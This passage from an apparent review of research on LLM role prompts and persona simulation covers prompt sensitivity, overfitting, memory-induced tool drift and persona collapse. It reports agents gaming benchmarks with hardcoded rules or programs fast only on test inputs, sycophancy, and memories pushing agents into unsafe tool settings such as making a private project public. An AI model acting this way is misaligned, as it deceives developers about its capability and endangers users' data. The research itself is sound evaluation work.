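On the old requests, the sensitivity is 92 − 81 = 11 points. The original prompt's overfitting is 92 − 74 = 18 points. The original also loses its lead on the new requests, so part of that lead probably came from how well its exact wording fit the old ones. A developer who tested only the original prompt on the old requests would see a score of 92 and miss both problems.

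An agent can be insensitive to the wording of its prompt and still play its role badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, echoed its partner in most simulated sales with each of the three role descriptions that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested.

### Formatting and scoring

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the format of a prompt. For example, they might put labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:" in capitals or on separate lines. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, using open models such as LLaMA 2. The median difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. For LLaMA 2 13B, the difference reached 76 points on one task.

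Performance still varied widely between prompt formats in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. When one of the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA 2 led the other by at least 2 points, switching to another format put the other ahead by at least 2 points about 14 per cent of the time.

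GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 formats. Adding formats can widen a spread but not narrow it, because the spread depends only on the best and worst results, so GPT-3.5 was probably steadier than the small difference between 6.4 and 7.5 suggests.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring method. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which permitted answer the model assigned the highest probability, without having it write a reply. Other tests search the reply for an exact string. A model capable of answering correctly can fail either test if a new prompt makes it word the answer differently, such as "doctor" when the test requires "physician".

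Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, using both rigid scoring and a model judge that compared meanings. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. A rule-based scorer for mathematics that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

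Human raters then checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. Hua and colleagues treat this as evidence of stability, but it also means that the template changed the outcome for the other 27 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48 per cent. An average can stay level while gains on some questions cancel losses on others, so a hotel guest who asks a question in one wording may still get a wrong answer that another wording would have avoided.

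### Rewording requests to current agents

A test can avoid most scoring problems by checking what the agent did. τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline customers, compares the final state of the airline's database with the correct one, so the wording of the agent's replies does not affect the score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 26 τ-bench tasks and 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark.

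GPT-4o reworded each task in five ways. A customer might ask to "end my plan", for instance, instead of to "cancel my subscription". The measure is

robustness = min(accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1)

An agent that completes 80 per cent of the original tasks and 72 per cent of the reworded ones has a robustness of 0.9. Scores differed substantially between models, and the latest models had generally improved only modestly. Most models performed well when the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the data format, but rewording a request often lowered performance more than a broken tool did.

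Better scoring therefore does not eliminate the problem. But the measure compares averages, so it misses cases where a rewording helps with one task and hurts with another. It also concerns the customer's request rather than the prompt that gives the agent its role.

Tests of rewording the instructions given to the agent itself have had mixed results. *KairosAgent* (2026) describes a forecasting agent whose accuracy rose or fell by at most 1.95 points when its developers reworded its rules for using tools. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave agents a folder of public-service records and open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want." One model produced a file or set itself a task in 30 per cent of runs with one wording of an open-ended prompt and 100 per cent with another.

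That test ran the reworded prompts on small, older models, which may explain part of the difference. The kind of instruction probably matters too, since an open-ended instruction doesn't specify the model's job, and small cues in the wording can then change which task the model performs.

### Personas in surveys and questionnaires

When a model plays a person in a survey, researchers can compare its answers with those of real people, though no answer is simply correct. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the age, race, income, politics and other characteristics of 7,530 participants in American election surveys. The model played each participant 30 times and rated that person's feelings towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

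The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated ratings varied too little. This would mislead a researcher who used them to plan a survey. For a 99 per cent chance of detecting a change of d points, when answers have a standard deviation of s, a survey needs about

n = (4.29 × s / d)²

people, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Bisbee and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to the growth since 2012 in the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. The real answers (s = 31.4, d = 7.8) call for about 300 people. ChatGPT's answers (s = 16.1, d = 12.5) call for about 30, so a survey planned on them would be far too small.

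When Bisbee and colleagues left a person's politics out of the prompt, the errors became much larger for political parties and for some other groups, including Muslims. The shorter prompt contained less information, so this is not prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, a working paper on 18 models. They gave the models the same facts in the same words and changed only the order, which could change an estimate of public opinion by ten points or more.

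Results can change even if the prompt stays the same. Bisbee and colleagues sent the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were close to those from April. By July, OpenAI had updated the model, and the coldest ratings had become warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler. A prompt that passed its tests may therefore need testing again after every update.

Some answers also change by chance when the same model reads the same prompt twice. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) accounted for this in tests of two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Reversing the answer options changed about 10 per cent of answers and rewording the persona changed about 9 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent from chance alone.

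How much the wording matters also depends on the task. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared three versions of a persona prompt, which began with "You are participating", "Imagine you are a person" and "You have been recruited". With DeepSeek V3.2, the score for reproducing human behaviour varied by 1.3 points in one study and by 13.3 in another, so testing only the first study would have suggested that the wording hardly mattered.

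Rewording a personality questionnaire can also change a model's scores. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) used three equivalent prompts to ask the same questions and got significantly different scores from the same model. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) gave reworded questionnaires to both people and models, and found that people's results were stable while the models' were volatile.

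Rewording a questionnaire without changing its meaning is difficult. *CAPE* (2025) changed the item "Worry about things" to "Have anxiety about situations", and its researchers checked the new wording by hand. Even so, some people who worry would hesitate to say that they have anxiety. Comparing models with people is therefore more informative than testing models alone. A better questionnaire can also help. According to *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of such tests, option order has little effect on answers to TRAIT, a personality test designed for language models.

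The strength of the persona may also matter. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with an assigned characteristic at low, moderate or high intensity and then rated themselves. The table shows average self-ratings for three ways of writing the prompt.

| Prompt | Moderate intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Based on a rating scale | 15.1 | 30.1 |
| Written as text | 21.1 | 28.2 |
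| Text, reworded | 19.3 | 28.6 |

The spread was 6.0 points for moderate personas and 1.9 for strong ones. A model may find "moderate" harder to interpret than an extreme. Most of the spread came from switching between a scale and text, while rewording the text changed the moderate score by only 1.8 points.

Language models may still be usable for simulating people despite these findings, but researchers need to test more than one prompt. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, treat stability under rewording as a minimum requirement even for exploratory simulations. They also ask that the results hold across repeated runs and different models.

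### Patching a prompt case by case

Developers often improve a role prompt in a loop:

1. They try the prompt on a set of conversations.
2. They find a conversation that went wrong.
3. They add a rule or an example that should prevent the mistake.
4. They run the conversation again and keep the change if the agent now succeeds.

Suppose the hotel agent offers nothing to a guest who complains about noise, so the developer adds a rule to offer 10 per cent off whenever a guest mentions noise. The agent now passes that test case, but it may also offer the discount to someone who only asks before booking whether the bar is noisy. The developer's test set includes no such person, so the agent still gets a perfect score. After dozens of these patches, the prompt may fit the test set much better than it fits the role.

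Overfitting can occur even without a bad rule. For example, a developer might test ten versions of a prompt on 100 scenarios each and keep the one with the highest score, when every version would succeed in 70 per cent of all possible scenarios. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points, and the highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true rate. The chosen version therefore scores about 77 per cent in the test but only about 70 per cent on new scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios for each version, the gap would be only about 2 points.

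Testing a revised prompt only on new people makes it hard to tell whether the wording changed the agent's behaviour. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an agent that helped people reflect on their careers. The first prompt made it a "career reflection facilitator" that had to ask one question at a time and collect at least fifteen responses per session. Participants found it repetitive, so the team rewrote the prompt, making the agent a "conversation partner" with looser rules. The second group used only the new prompt, so any difference in the agent's behaviour could have come from the prompt or the people. To separate the two, the team would have had to test both prompts with the same kind of participants.

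The standard safeguard against prompt overfitting is a *held-out* set of scenarios that the developer does not use for tuning. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) found that many agent benchmarks had none. Most benchmarks contain only a few hundred tasks, and developers can write knowledge of those tasks directly into the agent. In principle, a table of stored answers could get a perfect score on many of these benchmarks.

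An agent called STeP has a subtler form of this problem. It led the rankings on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, with 35.8 per cent accuracy. To find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, it followed a fixed rule that added "/user/" and the person's name to the site's web address. The rule would stop working if the site changed the format of its addresses. When a task needs many such rules, these small risks compound, as errors do across the steps of a memory system.

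STeP's developers wanted to solve tasks known in advance, so fixed rules suited their purpose. But a company that chose an agent based on the rankings could easily overestimate how well it would work on other websites.

The more an agent has to handle, the more the held-out scenarios should differ from those used for tuning. The table applies this principle from *AI Agents That Matter* to a hotel agent. The last column shows how many of 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set or planned to create one.

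| What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed kind of problem | More problems of that kind | New requests for late check-out | 1 of 1 |
| One task in changing conditions | Changed conditions | A redesigned booking system | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one field | Whole tasks | Lost property, after tuning on bookings | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any field | Whole fields | Reception work at a clinic | 0 of 2 |

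A hotel role belongs in the third row because guests will ask for things the developer never listed. Testing on a few more held-out requests for late check-out would show very little about how the agent handles the rest of the job.

Later work suggests that overfitting is not inevitable. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews earlier studies that built new test sets for two well-known image collections. Models were less accurate on the new images, but those that improved on the old tests mostly improved on the new ones too. The paper's own experiments with AI research agents suggest that this is partly because successful strategies tend to be simple. The same may apply to role prompts, since a few general instructions leave less room for memorised cases than a long list of specific fixes.

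The test still has to resemble real use. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) examines agents that speed up small programs for graphics chips. An agent can write a program that is fast on the fixed test input but slow or broken elsewhere. The paper therefore compares the speed-up in the test with the speed-up when the program is used in training a real model. A similar check for a hotel agent would compare its test scores with how it handles real guests.

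Adding rules also brings diminishing returns. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) varied the instructions and other context while keeping the model the same. The table shows the average results.

| Context | Rated quality of the context | Agent's overall score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 4.37 | 3.15 | 4.11 |
| Structured | 8.08 | 5.49 | 1.33 |
| Hardened with extra controls | 8.68 | 5.16 | 1.56 |

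Structure helped a lot. The extra controls made the context appear better, but the agents did slightly worse, perhaps because they became too cautious. Anthropic removed most of Claude Code's system prompt without a measured loss, which also suggests that developers should sometimes test the effect of deleting a rule.

### Personal details in the wrong task

Even a well-tested prompt can contain a detail that the agent relies on too much. In one comparison by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, politics explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found a similar pattern across 28 European countries. The personas' characteristics explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as the same characteristics did among real people.

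Adding persona details to a prompt does not reliably make a simulation more accurate. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) found no clear overall improvement in two open models. Most answers barely changed, but accuracy fell sharply on a few questions and for some small groups.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied personal details in an agent's memory that should have no effect on its work. Their benchmark, MEMDRIFT, has 105 scenarios in which an agent does professional work and also has memories of the user's private life. In one scenario, the agent remembers that the user likes to skim novels. It has to merge a large product catalogue into a live system and should first run a "comprehensive" check. If it chooses "quick" instead, it has applied the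 user's reading habit to an unrelated task.

The scenarios cover five personal tendencies: impatience, thrift, a liking for simplicity, comfort with risk, and self-reliance. Each appears in three scenarios in each of seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. The test works as follows:

1. The agent makes the tool call without any memories of the user's habits.
2. It makes the call again with five or six neutral memories.
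3. It makes the call again with five or six memories that reflect one of the tendencies.
4. A fixed program counts the critical settings that changed from their value in the first call to a worse one.

The researchers repeated this five times per scenario and calculated

degradation = critical settings that got worse / all critical settings

drift = degradation with the personal tendency − degradation with neutral memories

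If two of four critical settings get worse with memories that include the tendency and none get worse with neutral memories, the drift is 0.5. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, average degradation was 0.38 to 0.83 with the tendency and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The degradation therefore came mainly from the memories' content about the user rather than from the presence of memories.

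These figures describe the worst case, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and revised them over several attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. The figures show that models are vulnerable, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user's memories cause harm.

The memories also sometimes shared words with the tool's settings, such as "quick". To test whether this explained the effect, the researchers gave each scenario memories that showed the same tendency but came from other scenarios and had no shared terms. The drift fell from 0.742 to 0.632 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 in GPT-5.4. Shared words explained much of the effect in GPT-5.4 but little of it in Gemini.

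Drift also occurred when three common memory systems selected what to store and retrieve. They often dropped the personal context and kept only a general preference. A note that someone skims novels could become a note that they prefer speed, much as "mild" disappeared from the food preference in Lam and colleagues' example. The agent then cannot tell that the preference was about novels.

Real tools have similar settings. The researchers scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 as vulnerable. They then tried to make GPT-5.2 drift, and succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 others. In one case, the agent made a software project public instead of private, which would have exposed code covered by American health-privacy rules. These tests used copies of the tools' descriptions, so no real project was at risk.

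To find the cause, Dabas and colleagues examined activations in Llama 3.3 70B. Memories of a tendency shifted the activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to follow that tendency at work. Shifting them in the opposite direction restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. The model apparently treats a fact about someone's private life much like an instruction about the job. It also attended more to the memories and less to the user's request and the tool's description.

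A defensive prompt was only partly effective. The researchers instructed GPT-5.4 to judge whether each memory was relevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. Its degradation fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 with neutral memories. The prompt may have fallen short because the model still had to read the memories before it could ignore them.

A filter can remove irrelevant memories before the agent reads them. A small model, Qwen3 8B, removed every harmful memory in MEMDRIFT, where the user's habits clearly have nothing to do with the task. It did much worse in 50 cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, keeping only 61.0 per cent of the relevant ones and letting through 10.3 per cent of the irrelevant ones. For instance, an agent planning meals should know that the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, but to recognise this memory as relevant, a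 filter has to infer that it implies a vegetarian diet. A larger model might make such inferences more often, at a higher cost per request.

Dabas and colleagues suspect that post-training rewards models for using personal details and rarely penalises them for using the wrong ones. They suggest training on scenarios like those in MEMDRIFT, but have not tested this. Such training would also need cases where personal details are relevant, like the meal plan, or the model might learn to ignore them altogether.

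## Convincing speech without consistent beliefs

Agents can state a preference and then talk as if they had never held it. This is the opposite of giving a personal preference too much weight, as an agent does when it lets a user's reading habits decide how it checks a database. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) looked for this inconsistency in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* by asking agents for their opinions and then having them discuss the same topics with each other.

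They used nine topics, from taxes and immigration to whether Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi. For each topic they created 4,800 agents, covering 960 combinations of age, gender, region, type of area and education. Each combination came in five versions: one with no opinion in the prompt, and four with a mild or strong leaning for or against. A mild leaning might be "You drink Pepsi", while a strong one adds that the agent abhors Coca-Cola. The test had four steps:

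1. The agent rates a statement, such as "Taxes help to meet the needs of society", from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). This is its preference.
2. It answers nine yes-or-no questions about how easily other people sway it. The number of yes answers is its openness.
3. The researchers pair agents with different combinations of preference, openness and leaning. One agent asks whether the other believes the statement, and they talk for up to five turns each.
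4. A model judge scores how much the two agree, from 1 to 5. Only the final score counts.

In the first version of the study, from September 2025, pairs with opposite views scored about 3.6 on average, which is on the agreeing side of the scale's midpoint of 3. Mooney and colleagues expected about 1.8, because they assumed that opposite views should lower the score as much as shared views raise it. If shared views lead to a score of 4.2, which is 1.2 above the midpoint, opposite views should lead to a score 1.2 below it. Fewer than 1 per cent of conversations scored below 3, so the agents hardly ever disagreed openly. Pairs who both disliked something also agreed less than pairs who both liked it.

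### Surface tests and deeper tests

A revised version of the study applies six tests to nine small models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The first two tests in the table measure only broad trends.

| A model passes if | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Agreement falls as the two preferences move apart | 5 of 9 |
| Agreement rises with the pair's combined openness | 7 of 9 |
| Strong leanings raise agreement between like-minded pairs and lower it between opposed pairs | 1 of 9 |
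| Pairs who both rate a statement 1 agree more than pairs who rate it differently | 0 of 9 |
| Like-minded pairs agree equally on contentious and harmless topics | 0 of 9 |
| Opposed pairs agree least when they are least open | 1 of 9 |

A model can pass the first test and still behave oddly, because the test only requires agreement to fall as the agents' views diverge. A fall from 4.2 for like-minded pairs to 3.6 for opposed pairs would pass, although the opposed pairs would still be agreeing. The deeper tests look at particular groups of agents. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, passed both surface tests, but its opposed pairs agreed more when both agents had strong leanings than when they did not.

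An agent gave the highest rating to the statement that beaches are better than mountains. In one of the researchers' sample conversations, it then met an agent that preferred mountains, and said that it liked both but that "the mountains are more my thing". Each reply sounds natural, so a reader would notice the contradiction only by checking the earlier rating.

Other samples raise doubts about the judge. Two agents who both preferred autumn to spring, and said so repeatedly, received a score of 2. Two others who both opposed immigration received a 1, meaning complete disagreement. The judge may have scored phrases like "Absolutely not" as disagreement with the partner, when both agents were rejecting the statement. If this happened often, it could explain much of the difference in scores between agents who shared a dislike and agents who shared a liking.

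The judge's instructions could also have hidden some of the agents' disagreement. They required a score of 3 when both agents listed pros and cons without taking a strong stance, which makes scores below 3 less likely.

The measure of openness also has a problem. The researchers counted every yes as a sign of openness, even though a yes to "Are you comfortable disagreeing with someone" or to the question about standing firm on well-researched decisions suggests independence. In the conversation about mountains, both agents scored 9, so each had said both that it tends to adapt to the majority and that it stands firm. The agents may have been saying yes to everything, and the test of closed-minded opponents depends on these scores.

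The fifth test is very strict. A model fails if any difference between topics is statistically significant, and with enough conversations even a tiny difference will be.

### What people would do

The assumption of symmetry may also be too strong for people. Two strangers with opposite views on taxes might look for common ground in a short conversation, and many people express different views in a survey than they do around other people.

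Mooney and colleagues address individual inconsistency by comparing groups of pairs, in which random contradictions should cancel out. Politeness would not cancel out, because it would push most scores in the same direction. They took their expectations from earlier social psychology research and did not test people the same way, so the size of the gap between agents and people remains unknown.

The models were also small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters in the first version and 0.6 to 12 billion in the revised version. The largest model from each company passed both surface tests, but none passed more than one of the four deeper ones. Larger models might do better, but several commercial models in Ko and Geiping's debates softened the position they had to defend, which suggests that size does not remove the tendency to agree.

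The study gives good evidence that small models avoid open disagreement. Its evidence about shared dislike and openness is much weaker.

### Stated beliefs and actions

An agent's behavior in a game with money can be measured without a judge, because each action is a number. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses the Trust Game, in which a player with $10 decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner then decides how much to return.

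The researchers first asked a model what it believed about different groups, such as which age groups would be the most trusting. The model then played the game as 50 different people. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order of the groups in the model's stated beliefs with their order in the game. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

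For Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, the median correlation across nine characteristics was 0.80. It fell to 0.40 when the question about beliefs included the rules of the game, although the rules might have been expected to help. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation stayed at about 0.50.

When the models predicted amounts in dollars, they exaggerated how much people's characteristics would matter when the models played those people. The share of variation in payments explained by openness to experience, a personality trait, was more than 50 percentage points higher in their predictions than in their play.

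The rankings are imprecise. Some characteristics, such as US citizenship, gave only correlations of 1 or −1, and 50 players is a small sample to split into several groups.

Mannekote and colleagues also asked models to predict their own payments over six rounds with a partner who always returned the same amount. The models' errors mostly grew the further ahead they predicted. People might also be poor at this, but the researchers did not test any.

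They then wrote the beliefs into the prompt. The table shows how well the models' payments matched those beliefs or, in the first row, the beliefs the models had stated.

| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The model's own, slightly reordered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |

The Llama models followed their own beliefs much better when the prompt included them, but they did not follow slightly different beliefs, and Gemma followed neither. A researcher simulating a society in which older people are more generous therefore cannot assume that stating this in the prompt will make the simulated older people act more generously.

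An earlier study of the same game, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), reports that GPT-4 agents behaved much like people. This result is compatible with the later one, because an agent can send amounts similar to those people send without acting on its stated beliefs.

Personality questionnaires show a similar gap. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared 12 models' reports of their own personality with their behaviour in tasks involving risk, honesty, stereotypes and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). People with more self-control, for example, tend to take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24 per cent of such links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those went in the same direction as in people, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

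The largest Qwen model, which has 235 billion parameters, did much better, with 82 per cent of its links in the same direction as people's. Size may therefore help, but the study included no reasoning models.

The researchers then gave the models an agreeable persona and used logistic regression to test whether they could detect it from the models' questionnaire answers and behaviour. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had the persona by 37 to 81 (β = 3.6 to 4.4, where the factor is e^β). The same increase in sycophantic behaviour multiplied the odds by 0.95 to 1.4 (β = −0.05 to 0.32), so the persona was barely detectable from behaviour.

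A persona for self-control had equally little effect on risk-taking. Later results from Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that part of the problem comes from asking about broad traits instead of specific intentions.

### Simulated people who grow alike

A researcher who simulates a population also needs its members to differ from each other. In *persona collapse*, a model given many different personas makes them behave similarly. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in eight models using 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies.

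Each persona answered a personality questionnaire with 44 items. Its answers form a point in a space with 44 dimensions, and the researchers compared these points with those of 2,058 real people using three measures:

- *Coverage* is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person nearby. "Nearby" depends on how close the person's nearest human neighbours are.
- *Uniformity* tests for clusters. For random points in the space and for a sample of simulated people, the researchers measure the distance to the nearest other simulated person and calculate

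  H = distances from random points / (distances from random points + distances from simulated people)

An even scatter gives an H of about 0.5. If the simulated people form tight clusters, the distances between them are small and H approaches 1.
- *Complexity* estimates how many independent ways neighbouring points differ.

The table shows the real people and four of the models. CoSER and MiniMax-M2-Her have extra training in role-playing.

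| Population | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model came close to people on all three measures. MiniMax-M2-Her produced the most varied answers, but they were mostly unlike those of any real person. Much of this variety was probably noise, because the model also followed its personas poorly. Adding more personas increased the models' coverage only slowly, and it stayed far below the coverage of the human sample, which grew quickly with sample size.

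Training a model for role-playing worsened the results in both cases where Xiao and colleagues could compare versions. Llama 3.1 8B had a coverage of 0.47. CoSER-Llama 8B, the version trained for role-playing, chose the middle option, 3, for 84 per cent of its answers.

Models that followed their personas more closely also exaggerated them. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each trait. The researchers measured the distance between the low and high groups with Cohen's d:

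d = difference between the group averages / standard deviation within the groups

The models that followed the assigned levels most closely all had a d above 6, and Qwen3 32B reached 13.7. Xiao and colleagues note that psychologists already call a d of 2 huge. Comparing the models with that figure overstates their exaggeration, because psychologists usually compare groups such as men and women, while these groups differ by definition in the trait being measured. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of the population differ by a d of about 4, so these models still exaggerated.

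The three assigned levels may also explain some of the clusters. A model that plays every "high" persona as equally high is following its prompt, even though real people fall anywhere between the levels. The human sample was also entirely American, while the personas came from many countries.

Collapse depended on the task. On 131 moral questions, CoSER-Llama 8B used the widest range of answers of any model, while Qwen3 4B gave the same answer for every persona on 17 of the questions. Politics explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in moral answers, although in some opinion surveys models relied on a persona's politics far too much.

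When the personas introduced themselves, 89 per cent mentioned their gender and 86 per cent their country, but only 30 per cent mentioned their age and 23 per cent their social class.

Bisbee and colleagues had already found that ChatGPT's simulated survey answers varied too little. Xiao and colleagues suspect that post-training contributes by pulling models towards one helpful character, the one the Assistant Axis tracks, but they tested no base models. They also tested no general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models exaggerated traits more, so making models larger may not be enough to solve the problem.

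### Agents built from interviews

Most of these personas were short lists of attributes. The best evidence that language models can simulate particular people comes from agents given much more information about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games. The researchers then gave a model each person's interview and had it answer other questions as that person.

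The first version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, became known for one figure: the agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. People do not always give the same answer twice, so the measure treats their own consistency as the limit:

normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy / person's accuracy after two weeks

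If a person repeats 80 per cent of their answers, an agent that predicts 68 per cent of that person's answers correctly would score 68 / 80 = 85 per cent. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, the 85 per cent is not the share of answers the agent got right. Agents given only people's demographic characteristics scored about 70 per cent in the first version.

Normalised accuracy also makes a weak method look strong. In the latest version of the study, from November 2026, always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3 per cent of the time. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency each method closed.

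| Information about the person | Accuracy | Normalised | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic characteristics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Demographic characteristics barely improved on the simple guess. Interviews helped a lot, and so did survey answers, which are cheaper to collect. An open model reached 75.2 per cent after training on other participants' information and answers to the same questions, but a researcher with a new question would not have those answers.

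Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions, including too little variation, exaggerated effects of experiments, and opinions that correlate too strongly with politics. Interviews and survey answers together closed a median of 53.5 per cent of the gap between demographic agents and real people, while the trained model closed 69.3 per cent.

Persona collapse therefore results partly from personas that contain little detail. A model is less likely to fall back on a stereotype when it has a person's own account of their life.

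The agents' answers improved, but neither interviews nor surveys improved their predictions of what people did in economic games with real money. The predictions did not improve even though these agents had far more information than those in the Trust Game. The agents also stayed too rational in the real-money games.

Agents that reproduce the opinions of a group may also fail to reproduce those of its individual members. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about their work and had agents judge ideas for new AI products on the workers' behalf. The overall distribution of the agents' ratings was realistic, but the ratings did not match those of the individual workers. A company could use such agents to estimate how many people might like an idea, but not which people.

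### Three meanings of internal state

These studies are easy to misread because researchers use terms such as "internal state" and "latent profile" for different things. The table separates three meanings.

| Internal state as | What researchers examine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stated answers | Replies to direct questions | Mooney and colleagues; *The Personality Illusion*; the first test by Mannekote and colleagues |
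| Activations | Numbers inside the model | Ghosh's truth direction; Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis |
| An external record | Text that the agent can read | Xiao and colleagues' profiles; Park and colleagues' interviews; written beliefs in the Trust Game |

Mooney and colleagues' latent profile consists of the agent's stated answers. The agent gave its ratings in separate calls. The conversation prompt repeated the agent's background but not those ratings, so the agent could not look up its earlier answers.

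This matters most for agents whose prompts don't give them a leaning. Describing an agent as a woman in her thirties from a southern city doesn't determine whether she prefers beaches or mountains, so the model may choose one answer on the questionnaire and another in conversation. Such a contradiction shows that the model had no fixed preference, much like the models that had not really chosen a secret number.

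Agents with strong leanings are a better test of whether models act on a preference, because the conversation prompt stated their opinion. Gemma 3 12B failed with these agents too, so the lack of a stated opinion does not fully explain its failures. The Trust Game results support this conclusion, since writing a belief into the prompt helped the Llama models but not Gemma.

None of these tests examined activations, so they cannot show that a model lacks internal beliefs. Activations are also hard to interpret, since removing Ghosh's truth direction hardly changed the models' answers.

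Park and colleagues instead test whether an agent's answers match those of a real person whose interview it has been given. An agent could pass this test by predicting well from the interview, without having any beliefs of its own. For survey research, good predictions may be enough.

### The dispute over social research

Researchers disagree about what simulated people are good for. Supporters say that simulations are cheaper and faster than studying real people, and that they can address questions that would be unethical to study by experiment. They can also cite some success. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model, small enough to run on a laptop, that predicts how answers to opinion surveys differ between groups. It got the direction of the difference right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based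 on demographic characteristics. The improvement is modest but useful, and it does not require any simulated person to have consistent beliefs.

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, object to stronger uses of agent simulations. Researchers often accept a simulation because its conversations look realistic, but an agent can sound like a voter without deciding as a voter would. The difference matters most when researchers compare policies, because the simulated voters must then respond correctly to a change that no real voters have experienced.

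Their second objection would apply even to agents with consistent beliefs. People's behaviour also depends on their surroundings, such as voting rules, prices and the posts a social network shows them. A simulation in which agents only exchange messages leaves these out. To predict what would happen if a platform showed fewer rumours, a simulation must include the system that selects the posts.

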